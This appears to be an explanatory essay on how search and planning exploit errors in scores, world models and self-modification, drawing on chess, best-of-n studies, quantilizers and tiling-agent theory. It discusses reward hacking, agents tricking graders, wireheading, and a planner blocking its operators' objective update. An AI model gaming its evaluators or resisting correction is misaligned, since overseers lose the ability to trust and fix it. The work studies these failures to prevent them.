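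In 1973, Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion in correspondence chess, described a characteristic failure he called the horizon effect. Suppose the opponent is about to trap and win a bishop. The capture will come on the fourth half-move (a half-move is one player's turn), and the program looks five half-moves ahead. A pawn sacrifice that forces a reply delays the capture to the sixth half-move, past the program's search, so the formula counts the bishop as safe. Losing a pawn scores better than losing a bishop, so the program gives up the pawn and then usually loses the bishop too.

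The formula's mistake about the bishop is ordinary, but search magnifies it. The program compares thousands of lines of play, and those in which a loss falls beyond the search horizon score higher than those that include it. The standard remedy is quiescence search, in which the program keeps following captures until the position settles and only then applies the formula. This handles most exchanges of pieces, but it can still miss a slow threat that lands beyond the horizon.

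Around 1980, Dana Nau and Don Beal independently found that in some games, searching deeper with minimax produces worse judgments, even if nothing unusual happens at the horizon. Nau called this pathology.

A toy calculation shows how search can magnify errors. Each position is either won or lost for the player to move and offers two moves, and the formula misjudges 10% of positions. A position is lost only if both moves lead to positions that are won for the opponent. A program that looks one move ahead therefore recognizes a loss only if it judges both of those positions correctly, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. Looking ahead has raised the error rate on lost positions from 10% to 19%.

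The error rate on won positions falls, to about 7% if wins and losses are scattered at random through the game, but this doesn't make up for the increase. If 62% of positions are won, the only proportion that stays the same from level to level, the overall error rate is 11.7% after looking one move ahead, 14.1% after two and 19.3% after four, so the program would do better to apply its formula to the current position without looking ahead.

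This result needs three conditions, and chess mostly violates all of them.

- Outcomes are scattered at random. In chess, a player who is a rook ahead is still winning after most sensible moves, so neighboring positions tend to have the same result. If all positions at the same depth shared one outcome in the toy game, and wins and losses were equally common at the start, looking two moves ahead would cut the error rate from 10% to about 3%. Nau compared two artificial games that differed in this respect. He found pathology where he had assigned final outcomes independently, and none where neighboring outcomes resembled each other.
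- The formula is as unreliable deep in the game as it is now. Real formulas tend to improve as the game approaches its end.
- The game never ends early. Judea Pearl argued in 1983 that common games escape pathology largely because they are full of traps, positions where a blunder ends the game at once. Search reports a checkmate with no error at all.

In practice, searching deeper helps a great deal. In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson had versions of his chess machine Belle play each other, differing only in how far they looked ahead, and the deeper versions won clearly. But *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) reports individual positions in chess endgames where looking further ahead led to worse decisions.

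Chess also suggests that the optimizer's curse should matter most when a search adds options without adding information about them. A deeper chess search does add information, because positions near the end of a game are easier to judge. Adding a hundredth equally good plan to a list of ninety-nine only adds another chance of overestimating one.

### Best-of-n selection

The most precise measurements of over-optimization come from language models. In best-of-n selection, one of the simplest forms of search, a model writes n answers to the same request, a scoring function rates them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Selection doesn't change the model, so it can't give the model a new goal.

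In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used OpenAI's GPT-3 models, now several generations old. Their scoring function was a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human ratings are expensive, they replaced human raters with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on the gold model's ratings. They could then select answers with a small model and check their quality with the gold one.

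They measured the amount of selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers. For best-of-n, the standard measure of this shift, KL divergence, is exactly ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as its square root, the gold score R, measured from the average score of unselected answers, followed this curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality rises until d = α/(2β) and then declines, eventually falling below that of an unselected answer if the curve continues to hold. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Best-of-n is a gentle form of search by this measure, because raising n from 1,000 to 60,000 increases d only from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality declined less.

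The decline can't be purely regressional. With normally distributed quality and noise, the correction formula above implies that expected quality always rises with the proxy score, though by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to the extremal variant, in which the selected answers become unlike those the reward model was trained on. The reward model is itself a trained network, so the problem could be specific to learned scores, and a written score might be safe.

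In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested search with a hand-written scoring rule. A fixed, trained network proposed up to 75 short movements for a robot arm. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the rule weighted task progress and safety equally. The researchers added known errors to the simulator, such as random errors of about 10 centimeters in the predicted positions of objects, then rescored each chosen movement with the same rule in an accurate simulator.

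In a task that required placing a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate score of the same movements fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In a task that required handing over a soda, safe completions fell from 5 in 10 attempts to 1 in 10. These tasks were chosen because they show the effect, and ten attempts is a small sample. Over all 60 tasks and three kinds of error, more search still helped a little. Going from 1 to 75 candidates increased safe completions from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator, and reduced safety-rule violations from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5%. So the errors eliminated about half of the gain in completions and most of the gain in safety.

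Filtering out movements that look dangerous doesn't solve this. Khattar and colleagues re-examined saved decisions with position errors, considering only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The number of decisions that still led to an unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Choosing more randomly among the high-scoring candidates raised safe completions by about four percentage points under two of the three kinds of error. With 600 attempts per setting, part of that gain could be chance.

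Whether more candidates help or hurt can come down to which answers have the more variable scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, consider problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, all normally distributed. The highest of n scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln n) standard deviations. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, the best wrong answer catches up at about:

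n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

With means one point apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the second standard deviation is 1.25, n* is almost 3,000. These figures are rough because the approximation is intended for large n, but they show why raising n from 10 to 1,000 might cause no trouble in one application and ruin the results in another.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that best-of-n is still statistically optimal by one common criterion, the rate at which its answers win comparisons, if n is tuned well. The paper also proposes a variant that keeps selected answers close to what the model would normally write, so that performance no longer drops as n grows.

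### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed a related idea for planners in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization* (2016). A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, such as plans experienced human dispatchers would draw up. It ranks those plans by the written objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best-scoring 1% of the dispatchers' plans.

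The appeal is a guarantee about harms that nobody thought to put in the objective. Let γ(a) be the probability of plan a under the base distribution. A quantilizer spreads its choice over a fraction q of the distribution, so it picks plan a with probability at most γ(a)/q. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that:

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

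If the dispatchers' plans cause an average of 5 dollars of unforeseen damage a day, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes at most 500 dollars a day on average. This bound holds even if the company doesn't know what the damage is or how to measure it. A maximizer has no such bound, because it might always choose the worst plan in the distribution.

Quantilizing also caps the optimizer's curse. If all plans are equally good and their scores have standard normal noise, the top 1% are overrated by about 2.67 standard deviations on average, however many plans there are. A maximizer's overestimate keeps growing with the number of plans.

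Best-of-n has a similar guarantee, because any particular bad answer is at most n times as likely to come out as it is in a single sample. Choosing the best of 100 samples is thus about as safe as using a quantilizer with q = 0.01. At n = 60,000 the guarantee is nearly useless unless bad answers are extremely rare in single samples.

A quantilizer almost never finds the best plan, and it can't choose a plan that the base distribution would never produce, which rules out much of what people want a powerful planner for. Reducing q gives better plans but weakens the bound in proportion. The bound also depends on how safe the base distribution is. If one dispatcher plan in a thousand is catastrophic, q = 0.001 guarantees nothing. If the system quantilizes each of ten successive decisions separately, the factors multiply, so q = 0.1 at each step allows an increase of up to ten billion times for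 the whole sequence.

### Does a written objective invite the search for errors?

Alex Turner thinks the problem is more fundamental than noise. In his essay against splitting alignment into inner and outer alignment, he imagines an agent that is meant to produce diamonds. Its designers give it a grader, a procedure that estimates how many diamonds a plan will yield, and make the agent search for the plan with the highest grade. Turner argues that if this design works perfectly, the agent will care about grades, not diamonds. It will therefore prefer any plan that tricks the grader into giving a higher grade.

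Turner is 95% confident that graders for real-world tasks will have inputs that they wrongly score highly, since the space of possible plans is enormous and a very capable agent would be searching it. The designers must then harden the grader against the agent, which is part of the same system. Turner would rather have training instill many small dispositions, such as a tendency to plan a route to a diamond when one is nearby, so that the agent has no single number to inflate.

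If he is right, an engineered optimizer fails in a way that some trained agents do not. Its search uses only the written criterion, so it has no inner alignment gap but is exposed to every error in that criterion.

The best reply is probably that Turner's argument counts against unrestricted search more than against written objectives. A trained agent that compares plans must also estimate how good they are, and the proof of the optimizer's curse applies to those estimates too. Turner grants that people often rate their plans and pick the one they feel best about, but says that a high rating isn't their goal. Someone who wants diamonds drops a plan on learning that the mine is empty, while an agent that wants high grades keeps the plan as long as the grader still rates it highly.

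Programmers can make a planner abandon a failing plan by applying a written objective to predicted diamonds instead of to somebody's opinion of the plan. When the world model learns that the mine is empty, it predicts fewer diamonds, and the planner picks another plan. Errors that nobody has discovered yet can still mislead the planner, as they can a trained agent. Chess programs show that a crude grader can work under enormous amounts of search if people can find and patch its characteristic errors.

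But chess has exact rules, and its programmers could observe the horizon effect in thousands of games. For open-ended tasks in the real world, Turner seems right that searching all possible plans for the one with the highest grade is risky, and a designer who wants to keep a written objective should limit the search, as a quantilizer does. His own alternative has a different weakness. It relies on training to produce an agent that cares about diamonds rather than something that merely accompanied them in training. This can fail, as it did when the maze agent learned to pursue red objects.

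## When a planner exploits errors in its model of the world

A planner can have the right objective and still choose a bad plan, because it applies the objective to predictions, which can be wrong. Suppose a delivery robot maximizes the chance that a parcel reaches the customer, which is what the company wants. A route consists of several legs, and on any leg the robot may tip over and ruin the delivery. The company built the robot's world model from trips on pavement, so the model gives every leg a 97% chance of success. That is right for pavement, but on gravel the true chance is 90%.

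| Route | Predicted success | Real success | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 legs of pavement | 74% | 74% | 0 points |
| 4 legs of pavement, 4 of gravel | 78% | 58% | 20 points |
| 6 legs of gravel | 83% | 53% | 30 points |

The planner chooses the gravel route, which has the highest predicted score because it is the shortest. It is actually the worst of the three routes and the one the model misjudges most. The overestimate comes entirely from model error. Choosing a plan because the model overestimates it is called model exploitation. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "planner overfitting" for behavior optimized to exploit errors in a model.

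Random noise alone can cause the optimizer's curse, but if the noise were redrawn each day, the planner's preferred route would vary. This error is systematic, so the planner keeps favoring gravel until someone corrects the model.

### How errors grow with the length of a plan

The model overrates a single gravel leg by 7 percentage points, and over six legs the error grows to 30. Learned models have a further problem. They usually predict one step at a time and use each prediction as the input for the next. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, point out that a model trained to predict a single step has received only real states as input. During planning it receives its own slightly wrong predictions, so errors can build up.

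*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives the problem a formal definition. Write J_M(π) for the total reward that the model predicts for a policy π, and J_T(π) for the reward it really earns. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

J_M(π) > J_M(π′) and J_T(π′) > J_T(π)

A model is exploitable if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from the real world. The paper proves that if a planner can choose from a continuous range of policies, including partly random ones, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it still ranks all policies correctly, or all policies score the same in the model or in reality.

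That sounds worse than it is. The theorem guarantees that a misranked pair exists somewhere, but the planner may never encounter it and the difference may be tiny. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead a planner can look without serious misrankings. Let each step earn a reward between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next. Call a misranking serious if the model and the real world both put a gap of more than ε between the two policies. Serious misrankings are impossible up to a horizon of:

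H = ((1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)) / 2

The horizon H here is roughly the number of future steps that count toward the total. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. To raise H to 101, δ must fall to 0.0001, so looking about nine times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate. This is because an error at any step can reduce the reward at every later step, so the possible loss grows with roughly the square of the horizon.

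This is a worst-case bound, and many models do better. But a low one-step error does not guarantee good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a world model on a simple navigation task. At the longer of two planning distances, the two versions with the lowest one-step error planned worse than a control that acted at random.

### Eurisko's fleets

Whether a plan exploits a model error depends on what the model is supposed to represent. For example, Eurisko's wargame fleet designs look different from three points of view.

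Under the Traveller rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 dropped to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first crew hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship and keep fighting at full strength.

Lenat describes several other finds of this kind. Most of the ships carried a single laser, which was nearly useless in combat but absorbed damage because of how the rules distributed hits. One tiny, agile ship was almost impossible to hit. If Eurisko was losing, this ship could hold the line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs and restarted the battle. When Lenat explained this to his opponent in the 1981 final, the opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

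Most other entrants used fleets of about 20 huge ships with enormous guns. The game's designers had arrived at a similar fleet with their own computer model, and Lenat had given Eurisko one like it as a starting point. Eurisko ended up with 96 smaller ships. In a typical battle, it had 46 ships left when the enemy had one.

Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries "synergistic loopholes" and thought that few of them might apply to real naval design. He didn't mind, because his goal was to win the tournament. Eurisko's simulator was built on the tournament's rules, so for his purpose it was right about crew hits and the design was a success.

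If a navy used the rulebook as a model of real ships, the same design would be model exploitation, since real crews don't shrink to powers of ten. The tournament's directors saw the rules as a specification of a good fleet and were chagrined that such a bizarre one had won, so for them it was closer to specification gaming. They changed the rules for 1982, for example by prohibiting repairs. The new rules interacted in other unforeseen ways, and Eurisko won again, this time mostly with fast ships that had no armor.

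### Bugs in simulators

Engineers who evolve designs in a simulator usually care about the real world, or at least about realistic physics. Like GenProg, their software keeps whatever scores well, even when the high score comes from a bug in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers in this field.

In one of them, Karl Sims was evolving virtual creatures that could swim. His simulator advanced time in small steps with the Euler method, which treats velocity as constant within each step. This worked well for typical motion, but errors accumulated when something moved very fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, which gave them free energy and drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. After Sims fixed this and similar bugs, the creatures evolved many ways of moving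 that obeyed the laws of physics.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for braking aircraft as they land on a carrier. Designs scored well if they put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Almost immediately, evolution produced designs with nearly perfect scores. They created a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero. The simulator then recorded no stress in landings that would have been disastrous.

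William Punch worked with physicists who wanted to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. Their energy formula gave an excellent score to an arrangement with every atom at the same point. The physicists patched the formula, but the evolutionary search then found a result that broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues list this case under misspecified fitness functions, because the energy formula was also the score. It seems at least as reasonable to call it model error, because low energy was what the physicists wanted and the formula calculated it incorrectly for some arrangements.

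The collection can't be used to estimate how common such exploits are, because its editors picked the best stories from 90 submissions. The stories may also make exploits seem easier to notice than they are. Impossible speeds, instant perfection and overlapping atoms were easy to spot, but the gravel route in the example has a predicted success rate of 83%, which would make nobody suspicious.

### Knowledge bases that prove anything

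Some planners use written facts and logical rules instead of a simulator. They look for a proof that a plan reaches the goal. If the facts contradict each other, such a proof exists for every plan.

Suppose the knowledge base contains both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open". If the bridge is open, then "the bridge is open or this plan delivers every parcel" is also true. But the bridge is not open, so the plan must deliver every parcel. The same argument works for any other conclusion.

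Contradictions occur in large knowledge bases. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues examined SUMO, a collection of general knowledge written in formal logic. The version they used had 55,588 formulas. Its maintainers believed it was consistent until a competition for theorem provers exposed a contradiction, and people later found and corrected others.

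Searching all the formulas at once is too slow, so the team's tool starts from one symbol, gathers formulas that help define it, and gives a theorem prover three seconds to derive a contradiction from them. The tool found 67 sets of contradictory formulas, all of which included the same faulty definition of the union of two sets. That definition used the relation "instance" where it should have used "member". After removing it, the team found no more contradictions. They also found two contradictions in OpenCyc, another collection of general knowledge. One came from formulas that confused periods of time with geographical regions.

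A clean result from this tool is only weak evidence of consistency, because about 85% of the SUMO tests ran out of time. A knowledge base can also be consistent but false. Still, people can repair this kind of error more easily than most, because a proof lists the formulas it uses and a person can trace an absurd conclusion back to its source. A contradiction can also go unnoticed for years because a weak prover never reaches it. Schulz and colleagues note that such contradictions came to light as theorem provers improved, so here too a stronger search finds more errors.

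### Longer searches in learned world models

The problem is harder to see in a learned world model, because the error isn't in a line of code that someone wrote. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured what happens when a planner searches such a model for longer. In their main experiment, an agent had to pass through a door in a wall between two rooms. The world model, DINO-WM, predicts a compressed form of what the agent's camera will see. The planner's written objective is to make the predicted final view match a picture of the goal.

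The planner predicts the results of 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predictions, and samples the next 300 near those. It normally runs 30 rounds of this. Tian and colleagues carried out the current plan after every round. The predicted result kept improving, but the actual success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and to 28% when they extended the search to 60. After 30 rounds, the planner failed on 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved.

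They traced this to a mistake in the training data. The recorded positions showed the agent moving half as far as it moved in the pictures. The model learned both, so it underestimated how far an action changes the agent's position, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. The model's error on held-out data looked normal, and its predicted score separated failed plans from successful ones only about as well as chance.

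Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven stopped solving between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point, while the other six stopped solving at most 8%.

### What the remedies do

Researchers have worked on this problem for decades, and most of the remedies below are older than the models they are now used with. Tian and colleagues compared several of them on the wall task.

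| Remedy | Real success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Check that predicted states match the planned actions | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |
| Search for 10 rounds, act, then plan once more | 88% |

In the last row, the agent gets a second attempt, so the result isn't directly comparable with the others. The consistency check, which is the team's own method, uses a small network to estimate the total movement the agent must have commanded between two successive predicted states. It lowers a plan's score if the plan's actions don't add up to that estimate. The check helped in all seven combinations that needed repair, but not where the search was already working well. On one such task, success fell from 67% to 52%.

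**Ensembles and uncertainty penalties.** An ensemble is a group of models trained separately for the same job. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to disagree where they are guessing, so their disagreement can serve as a warning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives a simple version. For each action in a plan, every model predicts the next state. The planner continues from the average prediction and treats the variance as the uncertainty u. The score of the plan is then:

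score = Σ γᵗ (rₜ − λuₜ)

Here rₜ is the predicted reward at step t, γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later steps, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. (The textbook's version also subtracts a cost for unsafe states.)

The weight can change which route the planner chooses. Suppose the predictions for the robot's routes have a standard deviation of 1 point for pavement, 8 for the mixed route and 15 for gravel. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation from each route's predicted success, pavement scores highest at 73, followed by the mixed route at 70 and gravel at 68. If it subtracts half a standard deviation, gravel again scores highest, at 75.5.

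Disagreement among the models can't reveal an error they all share. The ensemble recovered only about half of the lost success on the wall task, probably because models trained on wrong positions mostly make the same mistake.

A penalty can even do harm. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, tested one on a simulated robot that had to avoid obstacles it could only partly observe. The collision rate rose from 26% to 34% as the penalty increased. The penalty steered the robot toward places where its movements were easy to predict, including narrow corridors close to obstacles. Penalties based on predicted distance to obstacles, or on a network trained on past collisions, cut the rate to between 1% and 14%.

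Wang concludes that planners should base their estimates of risk on real outcomes. That may be right, but the planner's original objective only rewarded getting near the goal and had no term for collisions, so some of the improvement must come from a better objective rather than better protection against model error. Wang also limits the claim to partly observable settings with abrupt costs, and reports that uncertainty penalties give more sensible results elsewhere.

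Errors in the model compound less when a planner looks only a few steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) compares different planning horizons with the model held fixed. On each of the four tasks, the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, performance on three of the tasks was 9% to 86% lower than with the planner's usual setting.

Short plans end before they reach distant goals. Alrasheed and colleagues measured the effect by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors. On 16 robot-arm tasks, a planner that looked five steps ahead succeeded 92% of the time when the target was five steps away and 41% when it was 20 steps away. The planner scored plans by how close they came to the target, so useful detours, such as moving the gripper into position before grasping, could score poorly. This resembles the horizon effect in chess. Shortening the plan reduces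 model error, but the planner then needs another way to judge what happens after the plan ends, and that judgment can also be wrong.

Better models may ease the trade-off. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes how to make long predictions workable with an ensemble of 100 models and a change to the network that slows the growth of errors.

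Most robot planners carry out only the start of a plan, observe the result and plan again. This stops errors from accumulating over the whole task, but each new search can still exploit errors in the model. In Tian and colleagues' test of a robot arm that had to move a cube, replanning raised the success rate only from 64% to 70%, and adding their consistency check raised it to 81%.

Observations can also improve the model. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes a loop in which the planner produces plans, the researchers work out what those plans would have led to, and the model trains on the corrected results. The model then learns about the unusual situations that the planner steers toward, which recordings of expert behavior rarely contain. For the delivery robot, this would mean driving over gravel a few times and updating the 97%.

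All of this depends on failed tests doing little harm. The company loses a parcel when a robot tips over on gravel, and an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a simulated wall does no damage. If a plan can be tried only once, people have to find the error in the model before the search finds a plan that exploits it.

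## Drift when a system rewrites itself

A written objective stays fixed if the system cannot edit it. Otherwise, it lasts only as long as the system evaluates each proposed change by its current objective and rejects changes that would serve that objective badly. Suppose the delivery planner can rewrite its own code, and its objective U counts parcels marked as delivered. What the planner pursues could then change in three ways.

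- **The objective changes.** The planner replaces U with a count of parcels loaded onto vans.
- **The evaluation changes.** The definition of U stays the same, but the planner rewrites the code that reads the delivery records, and the new code also counts failed delivery attempts as deliveries.
- **A bug enters the decision code.** An edit meant to speed up the search reverses a comparison, so the planner now keeps the plan with the lowest score.

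Someone who checks only the definition of U would catch the new objective and miss both of the other changes.

When a system replaces its objective, the new one can also score a plan differently from the original, a gap that a planner with a fixed objective can't have. For example, if the original objective counts parcels that drivers mark as delivered and the new one counts parcels loaded, a plan that loads 12 parcels, of which 7 are marked delivered, scores 7 under the original and 12 under the new one. This difference of 5 contributes to the overestimate in the same way as the inner alignment gap does for a trained policy, although no training produced it.

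### Three agents that can change their own goals

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because a future version with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalized the argument and found that whether it holds depends on how the agent calculates the value of its actions.

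In their model, every action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of utility function for the next step. (In a second version, the agent chooses its next policy directly.) A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor γ, below 1, makes later steps count for less. Here hₖ is the history of the world up to step k, uₜ is the agent's present utility function, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have chosen by the end of step k. The agents differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in whose actions they expect.

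Suppose γ is 0.9 and the delivery planner scores 0.8 a day by working normally. Over an unlimited future, this is worth 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. The planner could replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It would then have no reason to deliver anything, and each later day would score only 0.1 under the original function.

| Agent | Expected value it maximizes | Who it assumes will act later | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it |
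|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₖ₊₁(hₖ) | Its present policy | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | Its present policy | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ uₜ(hₖ) | Whatever policy is in force by then | 8 | 1.7 |

The hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it has at that step, so switching to a function that always returns 1 earns the highest possible total, 1 / (1 − γ). Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its utility function to a constant 1. The agent then no longer needs to win. In the worst case, such an agent's only goal would be to survive so that it keeps receiving this score.

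The ignorant agent judges actions by its current utility function, but assumes that changing its code won't change how it acts. Replacing its goal therefore makes no difference to its calculation, and it may replace the goal by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents designed as if their actions could never affect themselves are typically ignorant in this sense. Many engineered planners probably are too, since a world model of roads and vans doesn't usually include the computer that runs the planner.

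Only the realistic agent keeps its goal. It predicts what its altered self would do and scores the result by its current goal. Today's deliveries would still earn 0.8 because the agent has already chosen today's work, but all later days together would add only 0.9 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.9.

The main theorem is that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose optimal actions by the original utility function. Suppose the agent is considering a policy that chooses a suboptimal action after some possible observation. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so adopting this policy has a lower expected value than taking the same action in the world and keeping the old policy. An agent that chooses the best action will therefore not adopt it. The same reasoning applies at every later step.

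Bill Hibbard proved in 2012 that at least one optimal policy does not modify itself. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, which is more useful for safety because the result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties between them.

### What the theorem assumes

Everitt and colleagues admit that the realistic agent's good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same utility function that the agent maximizes. It is harder to say whether a real system could meet the conditions.

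The theorem applies only if the agent plans optimally and knows what each modification would do to it. A program that edits its own code usually does neither, so the theorem doesn't protect against bugs in the decision code. The theorem also assumes that self-modifications affect the agent's beliefs and observations only through its later actions in the world. It doesn't cover changes that someone else makes to the agent, or situations that the agent's own actions can't lead to.

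The theorem also doesn't rule out changes to the utility function's input. If the chess agent were realistic, it would refuse to alter its utility function, but it might still alter the chess program to report a win. The utility function would stay the same but receive false input.

A realistic agent will also protect a bad goal. Suppose the company learns that drivers are scanning parcels at the depot gate and wants to replace U with a count of parcels customers have received. The new objective would lead to fewer scans, so the update scores badly under the present U. If the planner's world model includes the update and the planner can block it, it will rank blocking the update above allowing it. For the same reason, an agent can stop exploring, or stop learning what its users want, if doing so lowers its score under its current objective.

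### Requiring a proof before each rewrite

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter safeguard in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The initial software contains axioms that describe the hardware, the software itself and what the programmers know about the environment. It also contains a utility function chosen by the user. A proof searcher systematically tests candidate rewrites and proofs about them. It carries out a rewrite once it has proved that the rewrite will yield more utility than continuing to look for alternatives. Because the comparison includes the option of waiting for something better, Schmidhuber calls each such rewrite globally optimal. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) adds that this applies even to a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

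Like the realistic agent, the machine judges every rewrite by its current utility function, so it can change its goal only if the change serves the goal it already has. But its proofs depend on its axioms. If the axioms misdescribe the environment, a rewrite may never bring its proven benefit. If they contradict each other, as the formulas in the SUMO knowledge base did, there is a proof that every rewrite is beneficial, including harmful ones.

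### Why a successor is hard to trust

A system that requires proofs runs into trouble when a rewrite leaves later decisions to a new version of itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff analyzed this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *tiling agents* page covers the wider question of how an agent that "tiles", or keeps creating similar or slightly better versions of itself, can trust these versions to keep its goals.

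Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in a formal system S, that the action achieves its goal. It considers handing over to a faster successor that follows the same rule and also uses S. The agent can't check the successor's future actions one by one, because the successor is meant to find actions the agent hasn't thought of. It would need to argue more generally that the successor acts only if S proves that the action achieves the goal, that whatever S proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore achieve the goal.

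The agent can't prove the middle claim. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, applies to any S strong enough to do ordinary arithmetic. It says that if S proves "if S proves P, then P is true", then S also proves P. If S could prove that sentence for every P, including "0 = 1", then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent.

The agent could instead choose a successor that uses a weaker system, provided S can prove that the weaker system is reliable. That successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. If the agent has ten systems, and each can prove only the next weaker one reliable, the chain ends after nine handovers.

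An agent that requires proof would refuse even a harmless upgrade, so the obstacle doesn't mean that the successor will do anything wrong. The theorem about realistic agents avoids the obstacle by assuming that the agent can already calculate how any successor would behave.

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, observed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he didn't prove that such agents tile. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several tiling results for agents that use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning anything about its situation.

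In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy in advance. Demski and colleagues assume that the environment responds only to the agent's outward behavior, not to how it thinks. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is then another that produces the same behavior without it. Since the two policies are equally good, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is a theorem, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything at the start, leaving no later decision-maker to trust.

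The other version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead to poor coordination. In one of their examples, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice and then chooses again. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other choice will be green with probability p, pressing green is worth 10p and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p), so it presses red whenever p is below 1/3. Because pressing green twice pays more, such an agent would gain by rewriting itself.

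To prove a theorem for this version, Demski and colleagues have to assume that such coordination failures don't happen. They call the simplest form of this assumption "bold and unjustifiable" and try to replace it with weaker assumptions. A participant in *seeking collaborators*, a discussion on LessWrong, reports losing interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seem strong enough. The participant may be right about Löb's theorem, but there is still no proof that a realistic agent with limited computing power can trust its successors.

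### When Eurisko edited itself

Eurisko could change its own code without first producing a proof or a forecast. Its changes to its control loop "always resulted in bugs", which Lenat blames on the program's inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Eurisko could predict almost nothing about the effects of its changes, unlike the agent in Everitt and colleagues' model, which can predict them exactly.

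Storing the control loop as readable units helped Eurisko catch some faults. Each heuristic had a quick test for whether it might be relevant and a more thorough one for whether it really was. In heuristics that Eurisko had written itself, the quick test often took longer than the thorough one. Because the program recorded running times, it could notice and correct this. It could also detect when it was probably stuck in an infinite loop. But it could not use running times to identify a fast rule that did the wrong thing.

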